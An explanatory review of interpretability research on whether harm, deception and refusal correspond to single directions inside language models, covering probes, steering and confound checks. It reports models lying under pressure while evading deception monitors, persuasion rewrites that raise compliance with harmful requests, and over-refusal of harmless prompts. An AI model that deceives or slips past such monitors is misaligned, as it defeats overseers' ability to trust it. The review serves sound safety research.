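# Whether Human Safety Categories Such as Harm and Deception Map onto Single Representations in Language Models

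## What it means for a safety category to be one representation

Language models are neural networks, and each layer of the network represents text as long lists of numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, use those numbers to detect or change behavior that matters for safety, such as helping with a harmful request, refusing one, or lying. Most of this work starts from categories that people named, such as "deceptive" or "harmful". Experiments have to determine whether such a category corresponds to one representation inside a model, to several, or to a grouping that people would not make. The answer affects how well a detector built from one set of examples will work on another.

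*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a common way to build a monitor that detects when a model lies. The method feeds the model short factual statements as though the model had written them, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A simple classifier then learns to tell the two situations apart from the model's internal activations. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the monitor gave a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer 98.4% of the time in a game where the prompt tells the model to lie. When the prompt instead pressured the model into lying about facts it knew, the figure for the same monitor was 37.4%, which is worse than chance, although a person reading the transcripts would call both kinds of answer lies. The problem doesn't generally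 seem to be that the model lacks a signal to detect, since classifiers trained on a dataset's own examples scored at least 99.3% on nine of the ten datasets.

### Activations, directions and probes

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Here it comes from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. It is a vector h with n entries, where n is in the thousands. A direction is a vector r in the same space along which some property of the text or the model's behavior varies.

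The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means:

r = mean(h on lies) − mean(h on honest answers)

The vector r is the average activation over examples with the property minus the average over examples without it. In a toy model with two entries per activation, if lies average (4, 2) and honest answers average (1, 2), then r = (3, 0). Dividing r by its length gives r̂ = (1, 0), which keeps the direction and discards the size. A new answer with activation h gets the score h · r̂, the sum of the products of matching entries, which measures how far h lies along that direction. An answer with activation (3, 7) scores 3.

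A linear probe is a slightly more flexible scorer:

score(h) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training picks the weights w that best separate the labelled examples. These weights form a direction, so a probe always reads one direction. A probe's success therefore does not show that the model has only one direction for the category.

AUROC, the usual measure of a probe, is the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

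AUROC = P(score of a random lie > score of a random honest answer)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, so the 37.4% above, an AUROC of 0.374, means the ranking was wrong more often than right. AUROC measures only how well the examples in one set are ranked, whereas an alarm needs a fixed threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this difference mattered in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta. The model denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier checks showed that it knew them. A probe at the middle layer separated these lies well from honest answers in the same setting, but at a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, it flagged none of the lies.

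Two operations change activations while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction, and direction removal subtracts whatever lies along it. In the form that Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use:

steering: h′ = h + αr̂

removal: h′ = h − (h · r̂)r̂

The number α sets the strength of steering. In the toy model, steering with α = 2 moves (3, 7) to (5, 7), and removing the direction moves it to (0, 7). Neither changes the second entry, so any resulting change in behavior comes from this one direction.

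Cosine similarity compares two directions a and b regardless of length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly at right angles, and the typical size of their cosine is about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) puts this chance level at 0.02 for a model with 2,304 entries per activation. In that model, two directions with a cosine of 0.12 are six times above the chance level but still about 83 degrees apart.

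The plain cosine also treats all dimensions alike, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

The Mahalanobis cosine measures how similar two probes' directions are, giving little weight to dimensions along which the data hardly vary. Across pairs of datasets about truth and lying, it accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, meaning how well a probe trained on one dataset worked unchanged on the other. The plain cosine accounted for 56%.

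### Three claims inside "one representation"

A statement such as "deception is one direction in this model" can include three claims. The reading claim is that an observer can use some direction to tell deceptive cases from honest ones. The use claim is that the model relies on that direction when it deceives. The coverage claim is that every instance of deception involves that direction, whatever the topic or motive.

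Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and say that papers often conflate them. A representation has formed when a linear function of the activation predicts the label with an error below some tolerance. It is used when an intervention on the activation produces the matching change in the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the model must do worse at its task when that information is removed. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so that patching the information into an unrelated input makes the model treat that input as having the property. A pattern could meet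 all three conditions for one kind of lie and play no part in another, so researchers need to test separately whether it covers deception as a whole.

The best documented gap is that a probe can read a distinction from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?"). From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding the difference-in-means direction for the same distinction should have made the model more careful about invented places, but it reduced refusals and increased fabrication. In the same model, however, one vector both separated answers wrapped in code formatting from clean ones and, when added, removed the formatting on every query. None of 100 random directions had that effect. The models are small and the authors work at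 a company rather than in an established interpretability group, but the contrast within one model shows that whether the same direction works for both reading and control depends on the behavior.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe down into sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separate network learns without labels and of which only a few are active on any token. They ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13 to 27% of statements, compared with about 6% for features that only the probe favored and 1% for random features. When they built the rankings on one half of the data and measured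 the effects on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the difference is real but smaller than the first figures suggest. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) is consistent with these results. Probes confined to the directions with the largest effect on later computation lost little accuracy (a median of 90.4% against 93.8%) and steered the model much better.

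A statistically significant probe score does not show that a model uses the direction the probe found. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models giving way on an answer, one direction had a probe score of 0.632, well above chance, but removing it changed nothing. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, while removing one that scored 0.778 cut the rate of flipped answers by 4.8 percentage points. These results cover three models, too few to establish a cutoff score above which removal has an effect. Null results from steering also need careful interpretation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no ordered effect from small steering doses along a direction that recovered the truth perfectly, but the rate of true answers in that setting was already zero, so the experiment could only have detected an increase.

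Steering may also work where a probe can barely detect the behavior. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tried to detect uninstructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. A probe there reached a balanced accuracy of 0.530, where 0.5 is chance, yet directions taken from the same position were the best for steering. Subtracting the direction for omission lowered the average omission score of uninstructed answers from 49.7 to 14.0 on a scale of 100, and adding it raised the score to 87.8. This evidence comes from one model and one independent author, with another language model as the judge. Adding or subtracting a direction shows that the model responds to it, but removing it entirely is a closer test of whether the model depends on it.

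Evidence that a model uses a direction doesn't show that the direction covers the whole category. When Joad and colleagues removed a refusal direction derived from harmful requests, refusals of harmful requests collapsed. But the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests it declines for other reasons, such as being incomplete or asking for something it cannot do. Researchers who tested only harmful requests could easily have concluded that the direction controls refusal in general. Similarly, a direction that predicts a category well across many domains may not be one the model uses. Ying and colleagues trained on all their domains together and obtained a direction that predicted truth well in every domain. Yet steering Llama 3.1 8B along such a general direction slightly worsened its preference for correct answers, while most domain-specific directions slightly improved it.

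### Four possible findings

Take a category with several types, such as lies on instruction, lies under pressure and lies to please a user, and find a direction for each. Each can then be written as

r_k = s + t_k

where s is the shared part, common to all types, and t_k is the type-specific part that remains for type k. The possible findings differ in which term dominates, except for the last, which concerns the border of the category itself.

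| Finding | Directions for the types | A probe trained on one type | Removing one type's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Nearly parallel | Works on the other types | Weakens the behavior in all types |
| A shared part plus type-specific parts | Partly aligned | Works on some types, or less well on all | Weakens the behavior in some types and leaves a remainder in others |
| Several unrelated directions | Near the chance cosine | Fails on the other types | Affects only its own type |
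| A category merged with something else | Parallel to the direction of a different category | Also fires on cases people keep apart | Changes the other behavior too |

If the type-specific parts are equally long and at right angles to each other and to s, the cosine between two types' directions equals the fraction of each direction's squared length that comes from s. Luikham's directions for instructed and uninstructed fabrication had a cosine of 0.519, against a chance level of 0.011. On those assumptions, about half of each direction's squared length is shared and the rest is specific to its type.

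Real results rarely fill a whole row of the table, and low numbers are easy to overinterpret. Galeone and colleagues built two near-perfect detectors for the distinction between real and invented places and found a cosine of 0.11 between them. Many directions can separate the same two classes, so two nearly perpendicular probes do not establish two representations. Failed transfer is also weak evidence for separate representations. In the study by Ying and colleagues, truth probes scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on lies told to please a user. Training on all domains at once, however, produced a probe that worked on every one, so there was a general direction that probes trained on narrower data had missed.

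Merging is harder to notice because it doesn't show up in a test set containing only the category and its opposite. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes built on honest and deceptive instructions often fired on fiction and role-play. These probes may be picking up something like invention as opposed to recall, with deception as one case.

### The linear representation hypothesis

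The expectation that a category has a direction at all rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the proposal that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes it as a sum:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each c is the vector for one concept present in the text, and here n counts concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers the picture of a model adjusting sliders along many directions at once. How far a slider stands is the length of the activation's projection onto the direction, so on this view the same vector serves for detection and for control; *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) calls the assumption the core basis of most steering methods. A stricter version by Park and colleagues, as *The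 Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, asks two things of a direction r for an attribute m:

P(m | h + αr) > P(m | h), and P(z | h + αr) = P(z | h) for any unrelated attribute z

A safety category is one representation only if strengthening that representation makes that category of behavior more likely and leaves unrelated attributes unchanged. A representation that merges two categories would fail the second condition, since strengthening it would also change something people regard as separate.

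*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee and colleagues separate a strong form, in which all features are linear, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong form already faces counterexamples, such as the circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a feature found to be nonlinear was not one of the linear ones. Lee and colleagues propose stating every claim for a named model, layer, feature and dataset. They also point out that the mathematical arguments for linearity cover only the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which most of the safety probes above use.

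A human category need not match a feature in the model. Lee and colleagues recount how researchers probed a small network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but by whose piece it was rather than by color, which the researchers had not thought to test at first.

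Researchers came to expect a single direction by default after several groups in 2023 reported directions that separate true statements from false ones. In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* added to that expectation by reporting that one difference-in-means vector per model was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. By Lee and colleagues' count, the number of new papers that named the hypothesis rose from 11 in 2023 to 149 in 2024. A substantial fraction of the literature took linearity as a working assumption without testing it.

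To test whether a category is one representation, an experimenter first has to choose examples carefully, because a difference in means captures every difference between the two sets, including wording and topic. The experimenter then intervenes on the resulting direction to find out whether the model uses it. Only then is it worth comparing the directions for different types within the category and checking whether a probe for one type transfers to another. If the types might still share a hidden component, the experimenter can use concept erasure, which changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover one type's label, and then check which of the other types' labels can still be recovered. Finally, the experimenter sets aside the human labels and looks for divisions in the model's activations.

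## Choosing examples that separate a category from what usually comes with it

A difference-in-means direction is only as specific as the two sets of examples behind it. If an activation is a sum of one vector per property, as the linear representation hypothesis proposes, the direction is

r = d₁v₁ + d₂v₂ + … + dₖvₖ

where each v is the vector for one property, and the matching d is the share of positive examples with that property minus the share of negative examples with it. An experimenter looking for harm wants d to be 1 for harm and 0 for everything else. If every harmful prompt is an instruction and only 40% of the harmless prompts are, then d for instructions is 0.6, and more than half of the instruction vector ends up in the "harm" direction. This can easily happen with AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, because all of its prompts are instructions, as Xie, Qi and colleagues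 noted in *SORRY-Bench* (2024). A trained linear probe has the same weakness, since training puts weight on any property that predicts the label.

### Where the labels come from

Most experimenters define harm using a published safety taxonomy, which largely lists what companies and regulators want models to refuse. Xie and colleagues merged the category lists of ten earlier datasets. Four of them then reviewed the prompts that fit none of the merged categories, adding and splitting categories until they agreed on 44, including hate speech, fraud and legal advice. They expect developers who use the list to drop categories they consider permissible, since some are willing to let a model give legal advice and others think it too risky.

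*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit AI benchmarking association MLCommons, uses a shorter list of 12 hazards, defined by what an answer does. An answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Legal, medical, financial or electoral advice is acceptable with a disclaimer, even if it is wrong. SORRY-Bench ignores disclaimers and counts any answer with substantial content that helps with the request as fulfilling an unsafe instruction, so it would count the same legal advice against the model.

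The number of categories also varies. The taxonomy behind *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) has 314 categories at its finest level, drawn from eight government frameworks and 16 company policies. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven so that each class has enough training data. This makes sense for a classifier, but an experimenter who computes one harm direction per category will get seven, 12 or 314 directions depending on the list.

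Policies also change over time. Most earlier versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected most requests for advice on adult content, while GPT-4o mostly answers them. Xie and colleagues connect this to a policy document that OpenAI published in May 2024, which permits such discussion. They also point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany and is often legally protected in the United States.

Even with a category list in hand, people disagree about individual prompts. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

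κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a common safety dataset. They chose borderline prompts, to which a set of classifiers gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. On the prompts that more than one person labelled, kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55. If each annotator calls half the prompts harmful, that corresponds to agreement on about 78% of them. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of prompts. Agreement on ordinary prompts is presumably higher.

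In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied why annotators disagree, using 350 conversations each rated by 123 people. Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was abusive, although the instructions asked only about the model's reply. Others considered it unsafe for the model to change the subject instead of objecting, a case the policy did not settle. Groups of raters also differed in what they found acceptable. For example, a model built from millennials' ratings flagged a friendly change of subject after a user argued that the Earth is flat, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

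Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the disagreement. When Oesterling and colleagues had language models label items from BeaverTails, another common harm dataset, pairs of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20% of them. Labels from models may also understate how much people disagree. *StereoTales* (2026) compares harm ratings for 1,580 stereotyped associations, and the average spread in ratings of the same item was 1.00 points among people and 0.61 among 23 language models.

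A "harm" direction reflects one policy as one group of annotators applied it. An experimenter can reduce this problem by writing down the policy, recording whether each label applies to the prompt or the answer, and reporting results separately for examples the annotators agreed on. If a probe fails mainly on the disputed examples, the labels may be the cause, and the failure is weak evidence about whether the model has one representation or several.

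### Filling all four cells

Models refuse most requests that people call harmful and answer most that people call harmless, so harm and refusal nearly always occur together. The standard remedy is to cross the two factors and collect examples for every combination:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Declines to write ransomware | Explains a fake-invoice scheme |
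| Harmless request | Declines to explain how to kill a Python process | Explains how to back up files |

Write HR, HA, BR and BA for the mean activations in the four cells, where H is harmful, B is benign, R is refused and A is answered. The two directions are

harm = ½[(HR − BR) + (HA − BA)]

refusal = ½[(HR − HA) + (BR − BA)]

Each subtraction holds one factor fixed while the other changes. In a toy model where harm adds (3, 0) to an activation and refusal adds (0, 2), these formulas recover both vectors exactly. With only harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, an experimenter gets HR − BA = (3, 2) and cannot determine from those two sets which part is harm.

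Joad and colleagues ran the unmodified model on harmful and harmless prompts and sorted the prompts by whether it refused them, with 50 in each cell of their test set. The unmodified model therefore refuses exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, so an intervention could raise or lower either rate.

By contrast, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. This left out harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused, so their harm vectors could contain some refusal. To reduce this risk, they read activations at the last token of the user's instruction, where Zhao and colleagues (2025) had located the harm signal in experiments that separated harm from refusal.

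Harmful requests that the model answers are often the hardest of the four cells to fill, and the easy ways of getting them introduce new confounds. Xie and colleagues found that rewriting requests with persuasion techniques, such as an appeal to authority, raised the share that GPT-4o fulfilled from 30% to more than 80%. But if only the answered requests contain persuasive language, the refusal direction will also encode the absence of persuasion. Experimenters can avoid this by rewriting the prompts in all four cells the same way and keeping those that still produce the required behavior.

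Sorting answers into refused and answered also requires care. In the same study, keyword matching agreed with human judgments at a kappa of 0.37, because a model can apologize and then help anyway, or decline without using any of the expected words. GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.79, and a small model fine-tuned on human labels reached 0.81. Park and colleagues sorted responses with ten fixed phrases, such as "i cannot", and list this method among their study's limitations.

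### Matched pairs, the model's own answers and its beliefs

Within each cell, topic and wording can still differ. Park and colleagues wrote pairs of requests that match in both. A request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation is paired with one about heirloom tomatoes, and a request for a virus that deletes files is paired with one for a tool that backs them up. They used 100 pairs for each of 11 harm categories, 20 from each of five subcategories, so that no single subtopic dominated.

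Pairs are difficult to match completely. In several of the published pairs, the harmless version is also more cheerful. A post that mocks an ethnic group becomes one that celebrates its contributions, and a caption that romanticizes self-harm becomes one about healthy ways to cope. If many pairs differ in this way, the "harm" direction could partly represent negative sentiment. Adding harmless prompts with an unpleasant tone, such as a request for a blunt obituary of a dictator, would bring d for sentiment closer to 0.

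For behavior such as lying or refusing, a model's own answers are better evidence than answers written for it. When a model reads a scripted lie, its activations may reflect that the text differs from what it would have written, and a probe can learn to detect that mismatch. But the experimenter doesn't control the wording of the model's own answers. A practical compromise is to generate many answers to each prompt and keep honest and dishonest ones of similar length and style.

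An answer is a lie only if the model believes something else, so the experimenter has to establish the belief first. One way is to ask each question several times under a neutral prompt and keep those the model answers correctly every time. If the model then answers one of them falsely under pressure, it is more likely to be lying. Al Zami and colleagues likewise checked what the model knew before they counted its denials as lies. Without this check, some examples labelled "deceptive" may be errors. The questions the model gets wrong even under the neutral prompt are also useful, because they supply examples of honest mistakes. Without those examples, a probe meant to detect deception could be detecting false statements in general.

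### Comparing the probe with simpler explanations

Careful construction lowers the risk of a confound, but the experimenter still needs to check for one. The easiest way is to train a classifier that sees only the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, compared harm probes with a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short word sequences occur in each class. The probes scored at least 98% accuracy when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The naive Bayes classifier scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most combinations of datasets. Accuracy on those datasets therefore can't show whether a probe responds to harm or to vocabulary, although the result doesn't prove that the probes use word counts.

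Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful test prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes misclassified 63 to 92% of these rewrites as harmful. When the researchers also paraphrased two sets of the rewrites, the probes classified 83 to 100% correctly. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn sentence patterns and trigger words more than harm. This was clearly true of these probes, but their harmless training examples came from general-purpose datasets, which did not train the probes to ignore sentence form. The model may still have a representation of harm that probes would find if their harmful and harmless training examples were better matched.

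For deception, the natural text-only baseline is a language model that reads the transcript. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack et al., 2025) compares such a monitor with one that also sees a deception probe's score at each token, and reports a weak but encouraging gain from adding the scores. A text-only monitor can easily detect lying when the prompt contains an instruction to lie, so a high AUROC on instructed lies is poor evidence that a probe has found anything not evident from the text. Experimenters should report how much the probe adds to what a reader could work out from the same text.

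Another control is to run the same analysis on a model that has learned almost nothing. Maruyama and Pace did this with OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using 39 checkpoints from across its training. For each of seven types of harm in BeaverTails, such as violence and privacy violation, they computed a direction against harmless prompts from the general-purpose Alpaca dataset. At the earliest checkpoints, including one near random initialization, the AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher for every type. A model near random initialization has not learned a concept of harm, so its high AUROC cannot be evidence of one.

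Differences in vocabulary are the likely explanation. Even with random weights, a network gives each token its own arbitrary vector, and a weighted sum of those vectors can reveal which words are present. BeaverTails prompts contain words that Alpaca prompts rarely do. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the harmful test prompts with different vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It then rose over training and was high again after the final stages. Part of the later performance therefore comes from what the model learned. The original test could not show this because its scores were at the ceiling from the start.

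The AUROC of a truth probe on statements about cities instead began much lower and climbed gradually. The authors suspect that the truth dataset has fewer such shortcuts, though it may still have some. They also found that the seven harm directions already formed rough clusters at initialization. Comparisons between directions for different types of harm should therefore be repeated on an untrained model, because an apparent split between types can come from the vocabulary of each topic. The analysis covers one model, and LessWrong, the forum where it appeared, automatically rejected it under a rule against text produced with language models. The authors released their code and directions, so others can check it.

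In a shuffled-label control, the experimenter assigns "harmful" and "harmless" at random, retrains the probe and expects an AUROC near 0.5. Maruyama and Pace got an average of 0.51 over 20 shuffles, but at later checkpoints individual runs landed far above or below it. This can happen when a small chance imbalance in the random labels lines up with strong structure already in the activations. A real probe should therefore beat the whole range of results from many shuffles. Shuffling cannot reveal a confound such as wording, because it also breaks the link between the labels and the wording, so a probe that relies only on vocabulary easily passes this control.

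To test whether a direction extends beyond the topics in its training set, the experimenter can train on all types of harm except one and test on the one left out. Testing on a different dataset is harder for the probe, and the result is more difficult to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, a probe with 99.4% accuracy on data like its training set recognized 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. AdvBench differed from the training data in topics, phrasing and labelling policy, and any of these could be responsible. For example, AdvBench prompts are all instructions and the harmless training prompts came from an instruction dataset, so a probe that had learned sentence form would label the AdvBench prompts harmless.

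Holding out one topic at a time requires enough examples of each. In the ten older datasets that Xie and colleagues examined, self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud, so a direction averaged over all the prompts would reflect fraud more than self-harm. Their own dataset has ten prompts in each of 44 categories, all written as instructions, so it is better suited to comparing topics while holding phrasing fixed.

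The following signs suggest that a contrast has captured something other than the intended category:

| Sign | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A word-counting classifier does as well as the probe | The two sets use different vocabulary | Rewrite the test prompts with new words and compare again |
| The probe works on an untrained model | Word identity | Report only the gain over the untrained model |
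| The probe flags harmless prompts that have the same structure as harmful ones | Sentence form | Add harmless prompts in that form to the training set |
| The probe flags harmless prompts with alarming words | Trigger words | Add harmless uses of those words to the training set |
| Every harmful example is also a refusal | Harm and refusal mixed in one direction | Fill the two missing cells |
| A monitor that reads only the transcript does as well as a deception probe | The prompt or answer gives the lie away | Test on lies that the text does not reveal |
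| Accuracy collapses on another dataset | Topic, phrasing or labelling policy | Change one of them at a time |
| Some shuffled-label runs score nearly as high as the real probe | Strong structure unrelated to the label | Use more examples and report the full range of shuffles |
| Errors cluster on examples that annotators dispute | Unclear policy | Relabel them under a written policy or report them separately |

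## Testing whether harmfulness and refusal are separate

The vector in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* controls refusal, but researchers compute it from harmful and harmless requests, so it could just as well represent harm. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In three open chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, they looked for a double dissociation, meaning that either representation can change while the other stays the same.

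### Two token positions and a cluster score

A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark where the model's answer should begin. The model has read the whole request both at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt. Zhao and colleagues had reason to think that refusal forms at the template's closing tokens, so they compared the activations at these two positions.

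At each position and layer they computed two centers, the mean activation on harmful requests that the model refuses and the mean on harmless requests that it answers. The cluster score of a new activation h is

s(h) = cos(h, center of refused harmful) − cos(h, center of answered harmless)

An activation with a cosine of 0.8 to the first center and 0.5 to the second scores 0.3, which places it on the harmful-and-refused side. For ordinary requests a positive score could mean either harm or refusal, because the two occur together. The two odd cells, harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, separate the possibilities:

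| | Harmful but answered | Harmless but refused |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the position tracks harm | Positive | Negative |
| Expected if the position tracks refusal | Negative | Positive |
| Observed at the last token of the instruction | Positive | Negative |
| Observed at the last token of the prompt | Negative | Positive |

The researchers also checked the two tokens before the end of the instruction and every token between the two positions. Only the last token of the instruction showed the harm pattern in all three models.

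Half of this evidence comes from over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options" to make money and how to sever one's employment with a company. Both questions are harmless but contain a violent-sounding word. If refusal simply followed from a representation of harm, such requests should score as harmful. In Llama 2, they scored on the harmless side when scores were averaged over all layers. Many of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered still scored on the harmful side.

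Differences between the prompt datasets could explain part of this. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, and the answered harmless requests included other XSTest questions. If the activations at the end of the instruction partly reflected each dataset's style, the answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones would get the signs expected from their harmfulness. Style alone wouldn't explain why the signs reverse a few tokens later. An experimenter could test for an effect of style by leaving XSTest out when computing the harmless center.

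### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed two directions from the clusters. The harmfulness direction is the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean on harmless ones, at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction is the mean activation on refused requests minus the mean on answered ones, at the last token of the prompt.

Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse them. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. This result can't show whether the directions differ in meaning, because a model would refuse whether the added direction made it misclassify the request as harmful or directly triggered a refusal.

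The reply-inversion task makes the two possibilities predict opposite words. Suppose a user asks how to kill the lights in a room:

1. The experimenter places the request in a sentence about what the user wants.
2. After it comes a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, with an instruction to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
3. Without steering, the model answers "No", since switching off lights is harmless.
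4. The experimenter adds one of the two directions and records whether the answer changes.

"No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a word typical of refusals. A direction that makes the request seem harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", whereas a direction that only promotes refusal should leave it at "No". For a harmful request the correct answer is "Certainly", and the experimenter subtracts the directions instead. The results on Qwen2 were as follows:

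| Request | Steering | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Often changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmless | Subtract the refusal direction | No | Tends to become an affirmative word |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | Often changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

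Two other wordings of the question gave similar results on Qwen2, as did a separate wording on Llama 3. In the third row, the model gives the wrong answer about a harmless request. A simpler explanation than a changed judgment is that subtracting the refusal direction makes refusal-like words less likely, whatever the question.

The reply-inversion task is stronger evidence than the low cosine between the directions because it tests what the directions do. The cosine was about 0.1 on Llama 2. Chance is about 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries, so the two directions are slightly related. But directions with a low cosine can still reflect a single underlying distinction, as the two detectors for invented places showed. In the reply-inversion task, adding the harmfulness direction did not reinforce "No", as it should have if it were a noisy copy of the refusal direction. Adding it to an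 ordinary request produced refusals, which should not have happened if it simply promoted agreement. A representation of harm accounts for both results.

The task has some weaknesses. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, because adding it to the request alone had almost no effect. The comparison therefore varies both the direction and where it was added. This difference favors the refusal direction, which had more tokens to act on, but it still did not reverse the judgment. They also had to adapt the wording to each model, because these small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the request.

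A reader of the study also pointed out that "refusal rate" in this task means the share of "No" answers, and answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mostly produce the words typical of refusals, and that whether models also represent the broader idea of declining is an open question. The safest reading is that the refusal direction doesn't represent a judgment of harm, though the results are weaker evidence about what it does represent.

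### A classifier built on the harmfulness direction

If models represent harm even when they wrongly refuse or answer, a developer could read that representation directly. Zhao and colleagues averaged the cluster score at the last instruction token over all layers and called a request harmful if the average was positive. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and they named the result Latent Guard. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. In the table, the first number in each cell is Latent Guard's accuracy in percent and the second is Llama Guard 3's:

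| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | 100.0 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful but answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmful, with persuasive framing | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Harmful, inside a prompt template | 100.0 / 76.0 | 100.0 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |

With a fifth set of prompts included, Latent Guard won 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied one and lost three. Its largest loss was on Qwen2, where it recognized 53.5% of the template prompts and Llama Guard 3 recognized 91.4%. In many of these cases, the model had answered a request even though its activations still marked it as harmful.

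Harmless requests that the model refused are more consistent evidence of a separation than harmful requests that it answered. The refused harmless requests fell on the harmless side at least 78.5% of the time in all three models. The answered harmful requests fell on the harmful side 93.9% of the time on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. On those two newer models, more than 40% of the answered harmful requests were therefore scored as harmless. The model may have answered these because it did not represent them as harmful, so they don't show a dissociation.

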